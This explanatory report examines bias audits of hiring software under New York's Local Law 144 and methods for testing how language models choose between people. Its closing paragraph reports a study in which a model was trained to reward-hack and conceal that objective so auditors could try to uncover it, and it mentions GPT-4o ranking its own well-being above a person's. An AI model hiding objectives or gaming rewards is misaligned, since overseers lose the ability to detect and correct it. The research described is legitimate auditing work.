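The law does not require audits to check whether a tool picks people who are good at the job. Software that chose names at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, so it would look better than a useful test on which one group did somewhat worse. The city could fairly reply that employers already want good staff, whereas few had a reason to publish how each race fared. But an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, so it may not notice that a tool is useless. The omission also makes a low ratio hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that an American employer can defend a selection method that disadvantages one group by showing a "business necessity" for it. An impact ratio does not show whether that necessity exists.

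The law doesn't set a minimum acceptable ratio either. DCWP based the calculation on federal guidelines that contain the "four-fifths rule", under which enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a disadvantage for one group that may be unlawful. Under the guideline, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant. The city adopted the ratio but not the 0.8 threshold. In one worked example in the city's rule, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, because the law requires no action on any result. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to bring a complaint under them.

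The city also chose to have the audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of the public comments on the rule, which found that industry lobbying helped to keep the last three out. Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, though they must still publish its size and selection rate. In the city's example of a résumé-screening tool, an auditor could leave out the ratio for Native Americans, who are 41 of the 2,584 applicants.

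That exemption has a statistical rationale, because a single selection can noticeably change a small group's ratio. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. But the exemption also means that an audit is least likely to reveal how small groups are treated, and data from a longer period might have solved the problem. DCWP has not set a standard for statistical significance, so each auditor decides how much data is enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, as Rudner argued about scientists.

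### How pooling can hide a disparity

Vendors sell the same tool to many employers, and the city lets an auditor combine those employers' records. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. DCWP says the employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job.

Suppose two groups of applicants, X and Y, apply for two jobs.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio for Y |
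|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 300 (40%) | 132 of 300 (44%) | 1.00 |

Group Y fails the four-fifths test in both jobs. When the jobs are pooled, Y has the highest selection rate and X has the lower ratio, 0.91. This happens because two-thirds of Y's applicants applied for job A, which selects a much larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

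Pooling jobs can also make a fair tool look biased. A tool might select 80 per cent of each group's applicants for job A and 20 per cent for job B. If two-thirds of group X applied for A and two-thirds of group Y applied for B, with the rest applying for the other job, the pooled selection rates would be 60 per cent for X and 40 per cent for Y. Y's ratio would be 0.67, although the tool selected both groups at the same rate in each job.

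The argument for pooling is that many employers hire too few people for a reliable comparison. Even in the example, the gap in job B is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though the gap in job A is. An auditor could publish both the pooled figures and separate figures for every job with enough applicants.

### Four million applications, job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, has since shown that pooling conceals disparities in real hiring data. It covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Software from one vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

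Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each model, the employer picks at least 50 current employees in the role, and pymetrics trains the model to distinguish their game results from those of random people in its database. The model therefore scores applicants on how closely they resemble existing staff, not on how well they would do the job. It recommends anyone who scores above 0.5. Employers are likely to reject the rest, about 42 per cent of applications, without a person looking at them.

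With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they corrected for the number of positions tested. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

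| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The percentages in the middle rows describe where people applied, so they include many applicants whom the software recommended. The last row better measures how many applications may have been lost because of the disparity.

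pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers whom it funded found that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact. A vendor can thus test for bias in development and still produce unequal results once real people apply.

The study does not show that anyone broke the law. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but the researchers could not tell whether the models picked good employees or whether a less discriminatory method was available. They also applied an American test to hiring around the world. Only 16 per cent of applicants are recorded as living in the United States, though the country is missing for more than half. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, which removed many positions from the analysis, and the researchers think their count is too low as a result.

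The researchers needed access that few outsiders get. pymetrics gave them individual records and had 30 days to remove confidential information from a draft, but could not veto their conclusions. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to do so.

### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people from one employer to the next. Of those who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. The study's own comparison used each position's actual rejection rate, and repeated rejection was more common than chance would predict, however many positions people applied for.

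The paper's headline figure is that the software rejected every application from 4 per cent of the people who applied to ten positions. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. The result for people with four applications is better evidence because it covers more than 35,000 people.

One cause is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. If she played badly because she was ill, those results count in every application that uses pymetrics for most of a year. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so applying to a second company could not change the score.

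Some applicants may also have been rejected repeatedly because they were weaker, since even employers deciding independently would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that might lead separate employers to agree. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the repeated rejection comes from employers sharing a vendor.

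Applicants could in theory avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely. pymetrics ran a random sample of 939 people through 495 models for the researchers, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers considered only models that people with overlapping applications had faced, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. A recommendation only gets an application to a human recruiter.

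New York's audits cannot detect this problem because they compare groups within one tool's results. A tool could reject the same people everywhere and still have an impact ratio of 1 for every race. An employer cannot check either, because it does not see its competitors' rejections. *Algorithmic Pluralism* proposes that the federal employment regulator collect the data. But legislators would first have to decide that being rejected everywhere is a harm even when it has nothing to do with race or sex.

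### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues, including researchers from the ACLU, spent more than a year searching for the audits that Local Law 144 requires. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of that software.

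For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law or may have decided that its tool is exempt, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright's team called this "null compliance". The published results may well be better than typical, because an employer that expects a low impact ratio, such as 0.6, has good reason to decide that its tool is only one factor among several and is therefore exempt.

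Wright's team had found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.8, but 53 per cent of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below it. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is 56 per cent.

Missing data makes the impact ratios less reliable than they look. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The city requires auditors to count these people but forbids them to infer the missing details. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the city's own example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.84, and another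 250 applicants are unclassified. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

On this extreme assumption, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the published ratios. The figure would be 28 per cent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. That assumption is more plausible, but the calculation still uses the worst case for which applicants the tool selected.

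Some audits had little to do with real applicants. Employers without enough records may use "test data". To "allow for flexibility", DCWP has set no requirements for this data. One auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Different employers posted what appeared to be the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue, possibly because their data had been pooled. Applicants could not tell how much of the data came from the company they were applying to.

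No impact ratio can exceed 1 under the city's definition, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list impact ratios and the reliability of data among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, which sells a tool for complying with the law.

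### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of them never reached DCWP.

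DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. One company could account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. But differences of opinion alone can't easily explain the gap. DCWP's staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

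DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could matter most, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how an employer uses it. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, and so do Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both forecasts come from firms that sell services to employers worried about enforcement, so they warrant some caution. In August 2026, the city's DCWP web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2023 rule and answers. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it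 does not change what private employers must audit.

### DNA software that passes its audits

Better enforcement would not help much if an audit could follow every rule and still fail to test what matters. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in audits of software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software compares a sample from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the evidence fits if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. The result depends partly on the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample.

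A laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, partly to establish its limits. It might work well on mixtures from two people but not from five. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out what the tests should cover. Jin and colleagues compared it with five public test reports and concluded that all five could count as compliant, though none achieved everything the standard was meant to achieve. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software based on its failures. The reports avoided calling errors failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details an outsider would need to check their claims.

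The researchers blame the wording of ASB 018, which leaves key concepts undefined. It tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, and a laboratory can do that with little or no testing. Five reports are too few to show how common this is, and the laboratories were testing software for their own use, so these were not external audits. Federal judges have excluded results from samples outside a laboratory's tested range, so a laboratory that sets no clear range removes a ground for challenging its evidence. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

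New York's rule has almost the opposite weakness. It requires auditors to calculate particular numbers and gives formulas and worked examples, so they have much less room to comply with words alone. But those numbers measure something narrower than most people would expect from a "bias audit".

### Is a narrow measure better than none?

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to a bad system. Some claims about New York's audits fit that description. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that an audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of people in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.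 A rejected candidate who reads such a claim may decide that complaining is pointless.

The case for starting narrow is that a modest law can pass and a regulator can check it. Anyone with the totals can recompute an impact ratio, whereas experts could argue for years about whether a personality game predicts who will be good at sales. Requiring proof that a test predicts performance in every job would be expensive, and small employers might give up software that was fairer than their managers. The law also made employers publish figures they would probably have kept to themselves. More than half of the audits showed at least one ratio that a federal investigator might ask about.

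This argument for a simple ratio is persuasive, but it depends on someone checking the audits. New York accepted a narrow measure and then barely enforced it, so for the law's first two years the city had the disadvantages of a weak standard without the main benefit. Letting employers quietly decide that they were exempt made this worse, because it left the regulator with no audit to check in those cases.

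The city could improve the law in several ways while keeping its measure simple. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send their audits to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and stop employers from replacing old results. Bommasani and colleagues want ratios for each position. The city could also require audits to include the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses, and forbid anyone to describe the result as proof that a tool is unbiased. Vendors already hold most of the records needed for these changes. To deal with null compliance, the city could require employers that use screening software but claim an exemption to publish how much weight they give its scores.

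## Language models that choose between people

New York wrote its rules for software that scores or ranks applicants for a particular job. An employer can also paste two applications into a general-purpose language model and ask which person to hire. A bank could ask the same model who should get a loan, and a landlord could ask it whom to evict.

A language model is a program that developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. People or other models then compare its answers, and further training makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. Nobody has to define a good employee or a reliable tenant at either stage. An auditor can learn far less about hiring from the training targets, which are the next word and the evaluators' approval, than about the health-care score from "total cost". There may be no threshold to examine either, because the model just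 names a candidate. An auditor with white-box access would see billions of numbers, none of them labelled "experience" or "age".

A language model's answers give some facts about people more weight than others, and the auditor has to infer those weights from the model's choices. Researchers usually call a stable tendency to choose one thing over another a "preference". The word needn't imply that the model wants anything.

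### Swapping names and reversing the order

Paired testing, which began in research on housing and job discrimination, also works for language models. Rozado (2026) used it to test 20 models in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Rozado gave the models pairs of candidates and asked them to choose one from each pair. In some scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, a university place or a loan, and in others they lost a job or a home. Rozado then swapped the candidates' sexes, by changing both their names and a field labelled "gender", and asked again.

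Most models chose women slightly more often than men when the outcome was good, and chose the sexes about equally when the outcome was bad. Removing the gender field narrowed the gap but did not close it, probably because the candidates' names still indicated their sex. For ethnicity, most models showed no statistically significant difference in who got the good outcomes. Pooling all the models' decisions revealed an extremely small difference, which disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field.

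The order of the candidates mattered much more. When the outcome was good, most models tended to choose whoever came first in the prompt (the text a user gives the model).

An auditor can separate the two effects by reversing the order. Suppose Anna and Ben apply for the same job, and the auditor has two application files, X and Y. She puts each name on each file and lists each candidate both first and second, which gives four prompts. She submits each prompt 100 times. The results here are invented.

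| Listed first | Listed second | Picks of the first candidate | Picks of Anna | Picks of file X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, file X | Ben, file Y | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Ben, file Y | Anna, file X | 52 | 48 | 48 |
| Ben, file X | Anna, file Y | 72 | 28 | 72 |
| Anna, file Y | Ben, file X | 58 | 58 | 42 |
| Average | | 65 | 53 | 60 |

If a factor had no effect, its average would be 50 per cent. Being listed first therefore adds 15 percentage points, having the better file adds 10 and being named Anna adds 3. If the auditor had always listed Anna first, she would have run only the first and last prompts. The model picked Anna in 68 per cent of those, so the auditor might have reported a severe bias against men.

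Men's impact ratio in this example is 47/53, or 0.89, which passes the four-fifths test. The ratio for candidates listed second is 35/65, or 0.54, but New York's audits would not reveal it because they compare only sexes and ethnic groups. An employer that listed applications in the order they arrived would reward people who applied early. Listing them alphabetically would reward people with surnames early in the alphabet, which are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

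The employer can easily correct for the order of the files by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treating a changed answer as a tie. Somebody then has to decide how to break these ties, which the order of the files had previously settled by accident.

Smaller effects require much larger tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 3-point effect at the usual 5 per cent level, the auditor would need about 2,200 independent choices, compared with about 90 for the 15-point effect. She can't collect these by asking about Anna and Ben 2,200 times, because that would measure how the model treats those two names and files rather than women and men in general.

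Rozado recommends hiding sex and ethnicity from the model and monitoring the results for each group. Both steps are sensible, and monitoring is necessary because other details can still reveal a candidate's sex. The report came out in January 2026, so its models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lean differently. Rozado also describes an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but came closer to parity when assessing one at a time, so an employer's choice between these methods can change who benefits.

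### Turning choices into a scale

A paired test examines one attribute at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to put very different things on a single scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and presented the events in both orders.

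Models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A random-utility model, a statistical tool from economics and psychology, allows for this by treating the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. The curve for outcome x has a mean μ_x and a variance σ_x². The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. So if a language model picks x 84 times in 100, the mean for x is higher than the mean for y by one unit of their combined spread. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the answers.

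Fitting a scale also tests whether a model's answers are consistent, because no scale can reproduce answers that run in a circle, with x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options produced such a circle.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved in each country. They fitted a curve to the results,

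U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people, and a and b can differ between countries. The logarithm means that going from 10 people to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. Two options are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both countries, one life in the first is worth

exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a]

lives in the second. The researchers call this an exchange rate.

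The fitted curves for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life roughly as much as ten Christians' lives. They also implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that, when asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

An exchange rate of ten can come from a slight prejudice, though it sounds like an extreme one. Two hypothetical language models, both with a combined spread of 1, can illustrate this.

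| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to numbers (a) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gap between the countries (b₁ − b₂) | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Exchange rate | exp(2.3), about 10 | exp(2.3), about 10 |
| How often it picks the favoured country when the numbers are equal | 87% | 59% |

The second model favours one country only slightly. But the number of people who survive hardly affects its choices, so it takes ten lives to outweigh that preference. An auditor who publishes an exchange rate should therefore also publish how often the model made each choice.

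Another difficulty is that the prompt describes the two options as observations about the state of the world, so a model may compare them as news. News that doctors saved ten people from a terminal illness might be more encouraging from a country with few hospitals than from a rich one, because it suggests that care there is improving. Someone could prefer that news and still value lives in both countries equally. An auditor could test this explanation by stating in each option who lives and who dies.

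Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the scale of a small Llama model by training it to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model answered each question in the roles of six citizens, with profiles drawn from American census data. After training, the Llama model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of test questions, up from 73.2 per cent. The experiment shows that developers can change a model's scale, but because no real citizens voted, it doesn't show that the public would approve of the result.

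### A "no preference" option

The exchange rates come from questions that did not let the model call the options equal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries in two formats. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The researchers conclude that such answers largely result from the question format.

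They found similar instability when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. The shift in a model's answers was often bigger than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The ratings changed with the number of points on the scale, and with whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons before the rating produced the largest single shift.

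*Utility Engineering* predates these results but addresses a related worry about the order of the options. In its example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option was A. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, the model took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They infer that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and the scales fitted after averaging predicted other choices better.

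The car example is convincing evidence that GPT-4o's choices depended on the sum of money. The better predictions are less convincing evidence of indifference, because averaging would also improve predictions if position overrode a weak preference. Either explanation has the same consequence for applicants. Shortlisted candidates are usually closely matched, and when they are, the order of the files would decide who gets the job.

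Mazeika and colleagues had also checked that their scales were stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and inserted the questions into long programming tasks. The scales of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes. These results are compatible with Khan and colleagues' findings, since none of the checks added a neutral answer. Also, when a list includes items as different as kayaks and asteroid strikes, two scales can correlate strongly even if closely matched items, such as lives in two countries, swap places.

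The neutral answers undermine the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they don't show that it would treat the two nationalities equally in practice. Developers may well have trained it to answer sensitive questions diplomatically, for example by stating no preference. And a real decision may not allow a neutral answer. If an employer has one job to fill and tells the model to name one person, even a slight preference will decide some cases, so a forced choice is the more realistic test of that situation.

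Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Research in 2026 has turned to whether the fitted scales predict anything else. *Utility Engineering* gave some early evidence that they do, though still from answers to a questionnaire. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option highest on their scale more than 60 per cent of the time.

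*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference scales for religions, animals, countries and political policies, then tested whether models did better work when an outcome high on their scale was at stake than when a low one was. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which outcome was at stake in each. More than half the comparisons were ties, and overall the scales did not predict which piece of work was better. On one scale, the top religious outcome was saving 1,000 Christians, the group that had ranked far below atheists for GPT-4o. So even if the original exchange rates were accurate for GPT-4o, they may not hold for other models.

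*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on more realistic decisions, which the model made without reasoning first. In one scenario it processed visas for people whose affiliations suggested their religion. In another it allocated scarce bus seats in an evacuation, where neighbourhood names such as Country Club Heights implied who was rich. The researchers added context that favoured one group, such as a historical precedent, and then flipped it to favour the other. They found that such context shifts the implied exchange rates.

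Flipping the context so that it favours one group and then the other can expose a difference that a plain paired test would miss. Suppose a model picks each of two groups 50 times in 100. A precedent favouring the first group raises its count to 80, but the same precedent favouring the second raises that group's count only to 60. The study measures these shifts in log-odds, which here are ln(80/20) = 1.39 and ln(60/40) = 0.41. The model looks even-handed until it is given a reason to favour one group, and real case files contain many such reasons.

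### Where written principles conflict

Some developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave and that they use in training. It is the closest thing to a statement of a language model's target, but its many principles can conflict.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for conflicts between values. They sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, and used language models to write requests in which the two values conflict. Twelve models answered the requests, and each answer was scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. The standard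 deviation is 1.5 when, for example, half the models score 5 and half score 2. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

The researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which they describe as the only detailed one public at the time, to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in it. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind.

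| Requests | All five models comply | No model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five different answers all break the rules, it is reasonable to infer that the rules may be impossible to satisfy. Such cases are uncommon even where disagreement is high, but the count depends heavily on how many judges must object. In the band with the most disagreement, all five answers failed in 9.7 per cent of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough. The judges agreed with one another only about 70 per cent of the time.

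The evaluating models' disagreements show what the specification leaves open. In one request, a parent planning to homeschool wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but would still prepare the children for college. The model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied with the specification because the request was permissible and the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Answering such a request requires weighing a parent's authority against a child's education, and the specification can be read to support either judgement.

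Another request was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One model's answer stressed social equity and another's stressed the market. The judges found that both broke the instruction to be objective, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that a neutral answer exists. If a company follows either model's advice, some customers will pay more because of a priority that nobody wrote down.

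Three of the five researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the document they tested belonged to a competitor. Of the models used as judges, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet faulted the largest share of the OpenAI models' answers, at 48.1 per cent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, made by Google, which had no obvious stake, faulted 36.5 per cent, about the same share as OpenAI's o3, and majority voting limits the influence of any one judge. All twelve models are now out of date, and developers may have revised their documents.

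The method finds conflicts that models resolve differently, so it can easily miss a value judgement that they all share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present any point of view on request. Many readers will agree with the refusal, but comparing the models would not have drawn attention to it. *Utility Engineering* also found that models' scales become more alike as the models become more capable.

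### Agents that decide for their users

Companies now sell AI agents that book trips, buy things and write messages for users. These agents can treat people differently by making different assumptions about what they want, even though they rarely have to choose between two people.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models' judgements about flights, flats and hotel rooms for a user who had described her wishes in words. If the judgements are consistent, each item has a single value in dollars, and the benefit of an offer is that value minus the price. Suppose a model estimates that a direct flight is worth $400 to the user and a flight with a stop $300. It should then choose the direct flight whenever it costs less than $100 extra. If it chooses the flight with a stop to save $60, at least one of its judgements about her is wrong. The study found inconsistency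 of this general kind. It also notes that a model could give consistent answers and still be wrong about the user.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for assumptions about whole groups. They took everyday activities from an official US time-use survey and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable options. A language model created 20 characters for each group, with names, backgrounds and personalities, and GPT-5.4 then chose an option for each character. They compared these choices across groups by race, gender identity and political ideology.

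A statistically significant difference appeared in 506 scenarios. Only 25 per cent of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character of any other ideology did. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option. Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels, such as online forms, 39.9 per cent of the time in the relevant scenarios, compared with 57.4 per cent for White, Black and Asian characters. If a real agent acted the same way, someone whose agent telephoned instead of filling in a form would have less of a record for a later complaint or appeal.

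The researchers searched for these 506 cases, so the total does not measure how common such differences are. They tested 804 combinations of activity and characteristic, and if a scenario showed no difference, GPT-5.4 could write up to three more. With up to four attempts per combination and a 5 per cent significance level, chance alone could produce about 150 of the cases at most. Most of the differences are probably not due to chance. When the researchers repeated 306 scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, which are far newer than GPT-4o, the groups ranked in the same order more than 90 per cent of the time.

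However, the repeat used the same characters. If the model that created them had made the Native American characters reserved, any other model that played them faithfully would make similar choices, and the stereotype could lie in the descriptions rather than the decisions. Real agents may also have to guess a user's background from her messages, whereas these characters' backgrounds were labelled.

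### What the crowd disagreed about

An auditor who has found 506 differences has to decide which to investigate first. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults two cases at a time and asked which more deserved a review for bias, collecting 8,010 choices in total.

The participants agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, choosing the same case in 52.9 per cent of repeated comparisons, when coin tosses would match in 50 per cent. The researchers could still use the participants' combined choices to place 70 of the 306 cases clearly above or below average, when random choices would have produced about 17. People gave priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases in which every character in a group did the same thing. The size of the difference between groups, which New York's audits are built to measure, affected people's choices only in cases about political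 ideology.

In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this portrayed women as frightened, another thought it realistic, and a third thought it revealed something about society. The researchers found opposing interpretations of 31 cases. Participants disagreed about when a group difference was a fault, not about the numbers. Some thought it was a fault only if it was inaccurate, while others objected to using sex or race as a reason at all, even where the stereotype might be true on average.

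Some participants relied on their own stereotypes. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, one person thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children. A popular vote would therefore tend to miss the prejudices that most voters share. Cases about gender identity ranked lowest, although some showed extreme differences. The participants were not a representative sample of the public or of the groups portrayed.

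The researchers recommend keeping dissenting explanations alongside the ranking and recruiting people from the groups concerned. This seems right, because an auditor can learn more from one good explanation than from the vote. If a participant says that Native American characters seem unsociable, auditors can test for that in other scenarios, even if nobody else chose that case.

### From test answers to a real decision

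A paired test is most informative when the auditor uses the employer's setup, with the same model version, the same instructions and real past applications in their usual order. If swapping the names then changes who gets an interview, she has shown that the names affected those decisions, without needing a theory about what the model values. The result holds for similar applications until the employer or the vendor changes the setup, which could happen the day after a yearly audit.

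A test of the same model in a public chat window is weaker evidence, because the employer's instructions and documents could strengthen or remove the effect. A fitted scale, such as GPT-4o's exchange rates, is weaker still. Those rates would have been a good reason to test a visa or charity tool by swapping nationalities, but they could not show what the tool would do. None of these methods can reliably find an objective that someone has deliberately trained a model to conceal.

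An employer can help the auditor by writing down its priorities, such as how much experience should count relative to qualifications. The auditor can then change one factor at a time in the test files and see whether the model's choices change as the employer intended. If the model keeps choosing whichever candidate appears first in the prompt, it isn't following those priorities.

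## Frontier AI developers and how much an auditor may see

An employer can show an auditor the instructions it gives a language model, but only the developer knows how it trained the model. The companies that build the most capable "frontier" models mostly keep the models' parameters and training data private. If one of these models favoured certain people, by design or by accident, an outside auditor would have to detect the bias with whatever access the company allowed.

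Researchers test auditors by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the developers wanted, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

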